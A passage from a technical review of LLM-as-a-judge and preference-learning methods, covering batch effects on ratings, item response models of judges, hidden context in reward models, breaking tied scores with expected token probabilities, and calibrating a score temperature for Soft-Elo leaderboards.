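Suppose a response has a quality of 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, and a rater sees it in one of four batches. Converting J to a rating from 1 to 5 with 1 + 4J gives:

| Qualities in the batch | R | F | Rating of the response at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
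| 20, 30, 40, 60, 70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 4.1 |
| 50, 60, 80, 90, 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| 20, 30, 40, 60, 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| 20, 60, 80, 90, 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The same response gets about a 4 in the weak batch and a 2 in the strong one. The last two batches have the same worst and best items, so they differ only in how the response ranks, and that difference still changes its rating by a full point. A severity term can't correct this because the rater is the same throughout. Raters will have more similar standards if they first see the same examples of very good and very bad responses and then rate a random mix.

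AI judges can have the same problem when a developer puts several items in one prompt to save money. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, gave five small models the same 2,000 items per task in different random batches of 25. The models changed between 11% and 22% of their yes-or-no decisions when judging harmful comments or grading students' answers, but only 3 to 4% when judging the star ratings of reviews, an easier task. Four larger models changed 6 to 15% of their decisions on the two harder tasks. Agreement with human labels barely changed overall, so a check of average accuracy would have missed the instability.

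The order of the items and the position of each one accounted for most of the variation, and the choice of neighbours had a smaller effect. That doesn't rule out the range and frequency principles, since random batches of 25 have similar mixes of quality. Testing those principles would require deliberately weak and strong batches. After a majority vote over 15 random batches, 8 to 18% of decisions still differed from those the models made when they saw each item alone. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one at a time and reusing the stored computation for the shared instructions to limit the extra computation.

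*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) offers weaker evidence of a contrast effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders and accepted 73.0% of those that followed a rejection, compared with 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Part of this gap could be arithmetic, because after an acceptable proposal, one fewer acceptable proposal remains among the other 29. That alone would produce a gap of 3.4 points if the model always gave each proposal the same verdict.

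### Item response models of AI judges

A consistent judge may still disagree with people, and Choi and colleagues test consistency and agreement separately. Their graded response model includes four versions of the prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. If the judge is consistent, its ratings under all four versions should be related equally strongly to the same latent quality. Choi and colleagues measure how much that strength varies across the versions and accept a coefficient of variation of up to 0.10.

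None of their seven judges met both this standard and a reliability of at least 0.7 on every criterion. For helpfulness on HelpSteer2, the coefficient was 0.08 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for GPT-4o-mini. More detailed instructions generally made judges less sensitive to wording but barely improved their reliability.

A judge can be consistent without agreeing with people. Judges of generated images had reliabilities between 0.80 and 0.96, the highest in the study, yet their scores barely correlated with human ratings. On text, the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.5, and on the summary-coherence task that Choi and colleagues plotted, estimated quality rose steadily with the human score. Rescaling can help when estimated quality rises with the human score, but it can't help the image judges, which seem to measure something other than what people rated.

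Choi and colleagues also report that AI judges perceive a wider range of quality than people do. On helpfulness, the distance between a judge's typical top-rated and bottom-rated responses was 1.6 to 1.9 times the human distance. But the model sets the unit of quality separately for each judge and for the human annotators, and noisy ratings pull its estimates towards the middle. A judge's range could therefore be wider just because its repeated ratings are more consistent than ratings from different annotators. They also tested only small changes to the prompt, so a reworded rubric would need its own check.

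When several AI judges rate the same responses, the threshold model can also combine their ratings. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, estimates thresholds and a discrimination for each judge, without human labels, and gives a judge weight roughly in proportion to the square of its discrimination. A third component lets ratings on one aspect, such as coherence, inform the estimate for another, such as relevance. Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten models and measured rank correlations with human ratings. With samples of only 50 items, adding the components one at a time gave:

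| Method | News summaries | Dialogue | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 | 0.715 | 0.441 |
| Thresholds per judge | 0.527 | 0.713 | 0.445 |
| Thresholds and discrimination | 0.540 | 0.723 | 0.450 |
| Full method | 0.545 | 0.728 | 0.450 |

Thresholds alone added almost nothing because every judge rated every item. A lenient judge therefore raised all the averages by about the same amount and left the ranking nearly unchanged. Correcting for leniency matters much more when different raters see different responses. The older Dawid–Skene method, which estimates a full table of error rates for each judge, scored 0.514, 0.702 and 0.420 on the same samples. It ignores the order of the categories, so it needs 20 parameters per judge on a five-point scale, compared with five for AGORA.

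The gains are consistent but small, and a rank correlation doesn't test whether the distances between scores are right. AGORA also assumes that judges err independently once quality is fixed. It estimates each judge's reliability from agreement among the judges, so if four of them reward length and the fifth does not, the fifth can get the least weight. Ahn notes that the combined score inherits any bias that all the judges share.

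Even after a model accounts for quality and severity, some responses remain harder to rate than others. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) examines this remaining difficulty by fitting the many-facet model to ratings from eight human raters and, separately, from 17 open-weight AI judges, all rating 1,600 news summaries on four aspects. For each summary and aspect, the paper averages the absolute difference between the actual ratings and the model's expected ratings. A large average means that ratings of that item are erratic in ways that severity doesn't explain.

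Estimated quality correlated at 0.37 between people and AI judges, but this leftover difficulty correlated at only 0.15. When the comparison included only expert annotators and the larger AI models, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the one for difficulty stayed low at 0.09. AI judges had more difficulty checking whether a summary agreed with its source, with 75% of cases above their median difficulty, compared with 51% for people. People had more difficulty judging coherence, with 57% of cases above their median, compared with 35% for AI judges.

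A conversion that uses one noise level per judge can therefore be wrong in a predictable way. A one-point gap in an AI judge's factual consistency ratings may deserve a probability closer to 0.5 than the same gap in its coherence ratings. But large residuals can also have causes other than noise. The model gives each rater a single severity for all four aspects, so a judge that is strict about facts and lenient about style has large residuals even if it is perfectly consistent. Cong and colleagues caution that model misfit can also contribute. Their evidence comes from one benchmark and judges with at most 14 billion parameters.

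### When raters want different things

Raters sometimes disagree about which of two responses is better, and differences in severity can't explain that. Suppose half the raters give A a 5 and B a 2, and the other half do the reverse. Every rater has the same average, so the many-facet model gives them equal severity. It also places A and B at the same quality and treats the conflict as noise. The pooled preference probability is 0.5, the same as if every rater were indifferent. An analyst can detect the split only if raters graded several of the same responses, which makes it possible to check whether the same people depart from the average together.

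Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse what a reward model learns from such data. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator was and which instructions they followed. They prove that with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the others.

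This is because, at the lowest loss, the model's predicted number of wins for each response equals its actual number. So if every pair appears equally often, a response with more total wins must have a higher reward, regardless of which opponents it beat.

This can reverse a majority preference. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B always beats C. B's average win rate is 70% and A's is 60%, so B gets the higher reward. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although the true figure is 40%. Without C, which every rater considers worse than B, A would get the higher reward. The learned preference between two responses can depend on which other responses the developer sampled.

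Borda count also doesn't account for how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers utility by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by 20 units for the other 20%. The average user gains 3.2 units, but the response with the information loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it lower.

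The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility when the variation around each response's average is independent and has the same distribution for every response, as in Thurstone's Case V with uncorrelated errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that outside such cases, anonymous comparisons can't always reveal the ranking by average utility, and Gölz and colleagues later quantified the resulting loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators can gain influence under Borda count by misreporting their preferences.

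Fitting a model directly to each person's utilities would recover the average only if one unit means the same for everyone. Correcting for rating style can remove this apparent advantage of ratings over comparisons. If each user rates both versions of the chatbot's answer and the analyst standardises within users, a loss of 1 and a gain of 20 become equally large, so the average again follows the majority's preference. The analyst can't tell from the ratings alone whether a wide spread reflects habit or strong feeling.

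As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to estimate a mean and a variance for each response. Its formula is Thurstone's law with unequal noise and no correlation. They tested it on Anthropic data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict without data on which instructions each annotator had followed.

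They then scored each response by a low point of its estimated distribution, which penalises responses that divide the annotators. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. Using the low point reduced this to 20%, or to 13% in a version that estimates a full set of probabilities, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two percentage points. But the estimated variance doesn't show which annotators disagree, and ordinary inconsistency also raises it.

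Later work tries to model the groups separately. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a hidden variable for each user, so that the reward can differ between people. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate objective and looks for models that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for collecting preferences over three responses at a time instead of two, because a ranking of three links several choices by the same person, while a pool of single, anonymous comparisons does not.

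## Getting usable ratings from AI judges

A threshold model can place a rating of 4 on the quality scale, but it can't separate two responses that both got a 4. AI judges often give most responses the same few ratings, so many pairs tie. The judge usually has finer information than its rating shows, and developers can recover some of it.

### Where the ties come from

A language model writes one token (a word, a number or part of one) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. When a prompt asks only for a rating from 1 to 5, the rating depends on one set of these probabilities. The software either takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Either way, it keeps only the chosen digit and discards the probabilities.

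In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate responses to 5,000 prompts, sampling each rating ten times. Even the most consistent models gave their most common rating in only 70 to 80% of samples, and some did so in only 40 to 50%. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale. On a 1 to 10 scale, two of the larger judges gave average ratings between 7 and 8 even to responses that GPT-4 had rejected in favour of another. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the high ratings to judges seeing each response alone, which makes most responses look strong.

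Their agreement figures show how often the ratings of two responses tied, and what happened when the scale got longer:

| Judge and scale | Agrees with GPT-4's preference | Tie | Reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

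With ten categories, Llama's tie rate fell by 15 percentage points, and its agreement rate rose by most of that amount. InternLM's tie rate fell by 35 points, but its agreement and reversal rates rose equally, as would happen if the ties were broken at random.

### What ties cost when choosing a response

Ties do the most damage when a judge has to pick the best of several responses to one prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, each with four responses from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 distinct values, roughly the number of multiples of five in that range, and gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. The dataset's reference scores tied on 16.1% of those pairs.

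Landesberg measures the loss using *recovery*, which is the judge's gain over a random choice divided by the gain from always choosing the best response. Suppose four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge gets 0.90. A judge that ties all four must choose at random, so it gets 0.74 on average and its recovery is zero. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%.

The judge gave a few of the 20 values in most of its responses, which was more of a problem than having only 20 values. If it had used all 20 equally often and independently, only 5% of pairs would have tied. Landesberg's simulation of coarser scales also suggests that 20 levels are enough to avoid most of the loss. Recovery fell only from 57.6% with continuous scores to 54.9% with 20 levels, though it dropped to 40.8% with five.

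The usual check on a judge, the correlation between its scores and reference scores across all responses, would have missed this. For GPT-5 that correlation was 0.47, but within prompts it was only 0.27. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, and those differences don't help to choose among answers to the same prompt. If scores and qualities were normally distributed and never tied, recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation, because a response that scores s standard deviations above its prompt's average has an expected quality only r · s standard deviations above average, where r is that correlation. Recovery would then have been 27%, but it was actually 21%. The gap understates how much ties reduced recovery, since they had already lowered the correlation.

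Rescaling the scores can't fix the problems caused by ties, because any conversion that keeps the order of the scores also keeps the ties. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges this way, their overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but their recovery barely changed. The same limit applies to the category positions that a threshold model estimates.

Asking for a direct comparison recovered much of the lost information when there were only two responses. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 gave ties 59.8% of the time when it scored the responses separately and 3.9% when it compared them. Recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores tied although the reference scores differed. Direct comparison broke nearly all of these ties, with 78.5% accuracy. The 7,000 pairs include 500 very easy ones, which inflate both recovery figures.

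The result reversed in a small test with four responses per prompt, where scores did better than comparisons of all six pairs. Over 100 prompts, recovery for GPT-4.1-mini was 26.2% from scores and 12.3% from comparisons. For GPT-5 it was 79.8% and 68.6%, over only 40 prompts, and the comparisons used about twice as many tokens. GPT-5's 79.8% is so far above its 21.0% in the main test that the two settings are hardly comparable. Developers who want to replace scores with comparisons should therefore try both on the actual task.

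### Averaging over the score tokens

A cheaper remedy keeps the separate ratings but uses all the probabilities behind them. If p_k is the probability of the token for rating k, the expected score is

m = Σ k · p_k

Suppose a judge computes these probabilities for two responses:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.7 |
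| Response B | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.3 |

Greedy decoding gives both responses a 4, but B's expected score is 0.6 higher because the judge nearly gave B a 5 and A a 3.

The probabilities of the rating tokens must add up to 1 before averaging. A judge may give some probability to other tokens, such as the start of a sentence. If the rating tokens' probabilities total only 0.9, an unadjusted sum lowers B's average rating from 4.3 to 3.87. Dividing the sum by that total corrects this. On a scale up to 100, developers should check whether the model writes a number such as 87 as one token or two, since with two tokens the first gives only the tens digit.

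The formula also treats the digits as equally spaced. A response that is certain to get a 4 and one that is equally likely to get a 3 or a 5 both have an expected score of 4.0. With the category positions from the earlier worked example (−0.69 for a 3, 0.13 for a 4 and 1.27 for a 5), the first response averages 0.13 and the second averages 0.29. Developers who have estimated positions for the judge's categories can average those instead of the digits.

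Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the expected score with the most likely score for four judges on two sets of human preferences. They varied the prompt and tested both ratings and comparisons. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the judges rated single responses from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, using the expected score raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0%, and that of the small Llama-3.1-8B from 72.2% to 79.3%.

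Nearly all of this gain comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of pairs, and the expected score picked the right response in 72% of those ties. Ties earn half a point in this test, so breaking them should add 0.17 · (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, close to the 4.0 observed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points observed.

A finer scale was no substitute for taking the expected score. When Wang, Zhang and Choi let GPT-4o use 99 ratings instead of nine, its most likely ratings tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs. Its expected scores, rounded to the nearest whole number, tied on only 3%. GPT-4o's probabilities thus differed between many responses that shared the same most likely rating.

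They also tried other ways to compare the two responses' rating probabilities. Subtracting a penalty for the chance of a low rating raised accuracy by about half a point on RewardBench. Another method, the *probability of superiority*, compares one rating drawn at random for each response. In the worked example, B's rating is higher 54% of the time, A's is higher 11.5%, and they tie otherwise. This method was about as accurate as the expected score, which is simpler and therefore a reasonable default.

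### What the spread of the probabilities means

If each tie counts as half a win, B wins 71% of the draws in the example. This is how often the judge's own ratings would favour B. It isn't a reliable preference probability, because a judge's training doesn't necessarily make it match the share of people who would choose B. For example, a model that has learned to rate jokes as quite good might give a 4 with near certainty to a joke that half of readers love and half dislike. The spread of ratings also depends on the sampling temperature, a software setting that controls how varied the random draws are. Halving the temperature raises A's probability of a 4 from 55% to 75%, even with the same response and readers.

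Landesberg checked judges' probabilities against reference labels on 490 pairs. When the comparison prompt asked for "A" or "B", the token probabilities were extreme. Where the probability of A averaged 0.98, A was better in only 61% of cases, and where it averaged 0.03, A was better in 31%. Asking the judge to state the probability as a number reduced the average error from 0.27 to 0.12, but A was still better in only 46% of the cases where the stated probability averaged 0.69. The conversion should therefore treat the expected scores as scores rather than as probabilities, using a score temperature that developers fit to real choices.

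### Judges that reason first or hide their probabilities

Many prompts ask the judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a rating, which concentrates the probabilities on fewer ratings. For GPT-4o on the nine-point scale, Wang, Zhang and Choi found an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 points with it. The judge may give a 3 with near certainty if its explanation mentions a wrong date, but a 5 with near certainty in another run where it overlooks the date. The token probabilities from a single run don't show this uncertainty because it comes from which explanation the judge writes.

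Leaving out the reasoning improved the expected scores in 30 of 40 cases, but it hurt small models when they had to name the better of two responses. One 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and a current model that depends on long reasoning may lose more without it. A developer who wants to keep the reasoning can run the judge several times and average the scores.

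Repeated runs also help when a company doesn't reveal its model's token probabilities, because the average of many random draws approaches the expected score. In the worked example, averaging just five ratings of each response put B ahead about 92% of the time, counting ties as half, and averaging ten raised that to about 98%.

On a sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg found that two or more responses tied for the top score 99% of the time. Averaging five scores per response reduced these ties to 29% and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Another version scored each response once, then rescored the top two only if neither had a clear lead. It reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls to the judge per prompt instead of 20.

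Developers who run an open model themselves can also train a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts quality from the model's internal activity just before it writes the rating. Girrbach and colleagues found that probes recovered useful information from judges whose token probabilities were poor, including one that didn't follow the instruction to output only a rating. Unlike averaging the token probabilities, probes require training data.

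### Choosing a scale length

Studies of scale length seem to contradict each other, with one favouring a short scale and another a long one. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement between the students' and models' average scores with an intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one group scores consistently higher. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale, and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale.

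The 0–5 scale's lead over 0–100 could easily be chance, since each figure has a standard error of around 0.02 with 150 items. The 0–10 scale did worse more consistently, coming last on five of the six benchmarks that supplied the items. It came first on the sixth, MT-Bench, which consists of open-ended questions to chatbots and is therefore the benchmark closest to most preference data. Because raters could use fractions on every scale, the study tested the range of the numbers, not how many categories a judge should have.

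Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, instead measured how often a judge's ratings conflict with its own comparisons. With ratings from 1 to 5, Llama-3.1-70B had conflicts on 23.3% of pairs. Using expected scores reduced this to 17.1%, a 100-point scale reduced it to 17.9%, and both together reduced it to 14.9%. For GPT-4o, the two changes together reduced conflicts from 28.0% to 22.6%.

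This measure counts equal ratings as a conflict whenever the comparison has a winner, so anything that breaks ties tends to lower the conflict rate. If all the conflicts in the 23.3% were such ties, breaking each one with a coin flip would have cut the rate to about 11.7% without adding any information. A separate test in *TrustJudge* suggests some real improvement. It compared the new method's score and the plain rating for each response with a reference score that people had checked. For Llama-3.1-70B, the new method's score was closer to the reference 51.8% of the time on a five-point scale and 54.5% on a 100-point scale.

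The two studies don't conflict, because Li and colleagues measured whether models give the same ratings as people, while *TrustJudge* measured whether a judge's ratings are consistent with each other. A judge that scores everything one point too high does badly on the first measure but may do perfectly on the second. A constant offset is harmless when converting ratings to preference probabilities, because judge-specific thresholds absorb it, but ties between responses to the same prompt cause problems. A short scale with clear labels, combined with expected scores, is a good starting point. The short scale keeps the number of thresholds small, and the expected scores still separate responses within a category.

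Ratings from different scales shouldn't be mixed without checking that they agree. Li and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to the same range and compared them across the three scales. Agreement within a model averaged above 0.9 for judging whether sentences had the same meaning, but only 0.74 on MT-Bench.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

A judge's scores and comparisons conflict much more often when the responses are similar. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the SAGE test in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* from 650 questions, each with an easy and a hard set of six answers. The easy set came from six models of very different ability, and the hard set came from a single model. GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons agreed on 77.7% of the easy pairs and 41.5% of the hard ones, the highest rates among 13 models. The lowest rate on the hard pairs was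 20.2%. Tied scores can't match a comparison that picks a winner, so these low rates don't mean that most preferences reversed.

SAGE also measures how often a judge's verdict changes when the two answers swap places. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent model, changed its verdict on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones, compared with 14.3% and 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat. For human graduates, the rates were 14.5% and 33.2%. The human rates aren't directly comparable with the models' because each model judged both orders, while Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people. The human rates therefore include disagreement between people.

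Asking a judge to write its criteria once per question and use them for every pair reduced these changes by 16.1%. Feng and colleagues conclude that judges otherwise shift their criteria from pair to pair. Most models became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without an explanation, though a few strong models stayed as consistent on the hard pairs.

The choice of format can also change which model looks better. In the 2023 experiments where ratings and comparisons disagreed nearly 60% of the time, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, then used each to pick the best of several responses. When people compared these picks with a reference model's responses, the comparison-trained reward model improved on the base model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead,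 the improvement was 4 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained one.

A judge with a high conflict rate can still be useful. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, point out that under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-likelihoods of the two possible verdicts on a pair differ by the gap in quality. A wrong verdict on a pair with a gap of 0.1 therefore does little harm to a ranking, while one on a pair with a gap of 3 does thirty times as much. They had six models compare school texts and student essays in both orders. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the human ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Across both collections, consistency on pairs with a large gap had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy, compared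 with 0.25 for pairs with a small gap.

Conflict rates are more informative when researchers report them separately for close and distant pairs. Some inconsistency on close pairs is correct when estimating a preference probability, provided the verdicts change randomly, because a judge that picks each response half the time implies a probability of 0.5. Gemma-3-4B's verdicts did not change randomly. In almost every pair where its verdict changed, it chose whichever text came first, so asking it again in the same order would have produced a confident preference for one of two nearly equal texts.

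## Fitting the conversion to real choices

Ratings alone can't show how many choices a two-point gap is worth. To find out, a project needs some pairs of responses that people have both rated and chosen between. It can then fit a curve that turns the first into the second. The simplest curve has one parameter:

P(A over B) = σ(b · s)

Here s is A's score minus B's, and b is the score temperature. The scores can be plain ratings, averages or the expected scores of an AI judge. People choose the higher-scored response more reliably when b is higher. If s is 2, the probability that they choose A is 0.88 when b is 1 and 0.73 when b is 0.5.

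The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw pairs from the same mix of prompts and models that the conversion will serve. Collect the scores, and have different people choose between the responses. A rater who misread a response while rating it may misread it again while choosing, which would make b too high.
2. Set aside about a fifth of the prompts, with all their pairs.
3. On the remaining pairs, find the b that makes the observed choices most probable. This means maximising Σ [y · log σ(b·s) + (1 − y) · log(1 − σ(b·s))], where y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. It is a logistic regression without an intercept, which any statistics package can run.
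4. Compare the predicted probabilities with the choices on the pairs set aside.

If every pair had the same gap, b would be the log-odds that the higher-scored response wins, divided by that gap. A win rate of 73% at a gap of 2 gives log(0.73/0.27)/2, or about 0.5. When gaps vary, the fitted b is a compromise between the values each gap would give on its own.

### Checking the probabilities

Predicted probabilities are calibrated if events given a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time. Suppose the held-out pairs are split equally between three gaps:

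| Score gap | People choosing the higher-scored response | Predicted with b = 1 | Predicted with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the predicted probability. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. The overconfident predictions with b = 1 fall below it. Expected calibration error summarises the diagram as the average distance between prediction and observation, weighted by the number of pairs in each group. It is 0.12 for b = 1 and 0.02 for b = 0.5. When the predictions take many values, analysts usually first sort the pairs into ten groups of equal size.

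With 1,000 held-out pairs in ten groups, this error would typically be about 0.03 by chance, even if the probabilities were perfect.

A low calibration error also doesn't mean that the scores are informative. If people choose the higher-scored response in 73% of all pairs, predicting 0.73 every time is perfectly calibrated but ignores the size of the gap between the scores. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 configurations of AI judges with workers' ratings of AI responses to job tasks. Calibration removed most of the judges' average error, yet the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. Some of the unexplained variance must come from the workers' own inconsistency, since each response had only one human rating. Projects should also report the average log-likelihood on held-out pairs, which improves when the predictions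 separate close pairs from clear ones.

### Eight judges and 55 models

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) applied the method to public votes from LMArena 100K, a multilingual set of Chatbot Arena comparisons. Eight open-weight judges each scored about 25,000 pairs of responses from 55 models. A judge saw both responses in one prompt and scored each from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity. The gap s is the difference between the two responses' scores, averaged over the six criteria and both orders of presentation.

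Larger gaps did predict more agreement with human voters. When the judge and the voter both picked a winner, they agreed 53% of the time at the smallest gaps and 85% at gaps above 4 points. The fitted b ranged from 0.36 to 0.60, so a two-point gap meant a preference probability of 67% to 77%, depending on the judge. For Qwen3-32B, fitting b reduced the calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03.

Kargi and Salinas then used these probabilities to build a leaderboard with their Soft-Elo method, which gives the Bradley-Terry model σ(b·s) for each comparison instead of the usual 1, ½ or 0. For each of the 55 models, they fitted b without any votes on that model, then compared the model's Elo rating from the judge with its rating from human votes.

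| Judge | Fitted b | Calibration error | Elo error, hard labels | Elo error, Soft-Elo | Change in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.36 | 0.040 | 63.4 | 17.1 | +0.003 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.54 | 0.058 | 55.9 | 15.7 | −0.011 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.38 | 0.051 | 48.2 | 21.0 | +0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.58 | 0.036 | 47.4 | 14.4 | −0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.60 | 0.102 | 46.0 | 13.6 | +0.003 |
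| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.41 | 0.055 | 43.9 | 24.5 | +0.004 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.46 | 0.031 | 34.5 | 19.8 | +0.009 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 0.027 | 27.5 | 16.7 | +0.005 |

The average error fell from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points. The order of the models barely changed; it was already nearly right under hard labels, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98.

Qwen3.5-27B has the lowest Elo error but the worst calibration. Kargi and Salinas report that its predictions were about 10 percentage points too high at every level of confidence. A maximum likelihood fit can't be overconfident at every level on the pairs used to fit it, because it balances overconfidence at some gaps with underconfidence at others. The calibration check probably used different pairs or differently processed scores.

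### Why hard labels stretch the scale

A judge can be much more consistent than the people it stands in for. Suppose model A outscores model B by one point on 80% of prompts and trails by one point on the rest, and that b is 0.5. People then choose the higher-scored response 62% of the time, so A wins 0.8 · 0.62 + 0.2 · 0.38, or 57%, of human votes, a lead of 51 Elo points. Hard labels give A an 80% win rate, a lead of 241 points. They rank the models correctly but exaggerate the lead because they leave out the human disagreement that sets the unit of the scale.

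The Arena results show this stretching at both ends. With hard labels, the weakest quarter of models came out 61 points too low on average and the strongest quarter 40 points too high.

Kargi and Salinas attribute the distortion to discarding the size of the gap, but one of their experiments suggests a simpler cause. When they replaced every win with a constant target of 0.75, however large the gap, the average error was 17.5 points, against 17.8 for Soft-Elo in the same experiment. They chose 0.75 after seeing the errors, and other values did worse, with errors of 27.0 points at 0.65 and 35.4 at 0.95. Still, a project could have found a good constant in advance by measuring how often people agree with the judge. When both picked a winner, they agreed between 72% and 77.5% of the time.

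For a leaderboard, most of the improvement seems to come from allowing for human disagreement at all. The gap matters more when the goal is to estimate the probability for a single pair, as with soft labels in training. A constant of 0.75 is far too high for pairs where people agree with the judge 53% of the time and too low for pairs where they agree 85% of the time.

Soft-Elo also overcorrects slightly, leaving the weakest quarter 12 points too high and the strongest quarter 24 points too low. This is probably because b is an average over all pairs. Judges' scores are noisy, so among pairs with the same gap, people probably choose the stronger model's response more often than the gap alone predicts.

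### When the data source changed

The results also held on LMArena 140K, a newer collection with more recent models. Seven of the judges had fitted values between 0.40 and 0.60, and Soft-Elo reduced their errors by 45 to 79%.

ComparIA, a French-language comparison site run by the French government, was a harder test. For five judges, b fell to between 0.30 and 0.37. For the two Qwen judges, it fell to 0.13 and 0.14, and their rating gaps had almost no relation to human choices. With Qwen3-32B, a two-point gap meant a 73% chance that people preferred the higher-rated response on the Arena data, but a 56% chance in French. Qwen3-32B also changed its preferred response in 46.8% of pairs when the two responses swapped places. Soft-Elo still reduced Qwen3-32B's average error from 62.4 to 49.7 points, but the rank correlation with the human leaderboard dropped from 0.81 to 0.58. When b is near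 zero, every probability is close to 0.5 and the models' scores bunch together, which can reduce the average error even as the ranking gets worse.

Reusing the old b added little error where the judge's scores remained informative. For the five non-Qwen judges, carrying b over from the first dataset raised the average error from 23.0 to 23.9 points on the newer Arena data and from 32.0 to 32.3 on the French data. The error margins transferred less well. Kargi and Salinas gave each model's Elo rating an interval meant to contain the human value 90% of the time. With margins from the first dataset, the intervals contained that value 71% of the time on the newer data and 82% on the French data.

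Changing the scoring scale requires a new b, because b is measured per point. In a test with three judges, b was between 4.4 and 4.9 for scores from 0 to 1, and between 0.037 and 0.051 for scores from 0 to 100. b also rises when each response's score is an average of several ratings instead of a single rating, because averages are less noisy and the same gap between two scores is therefore stronger evidence.

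### When one slope is too simple

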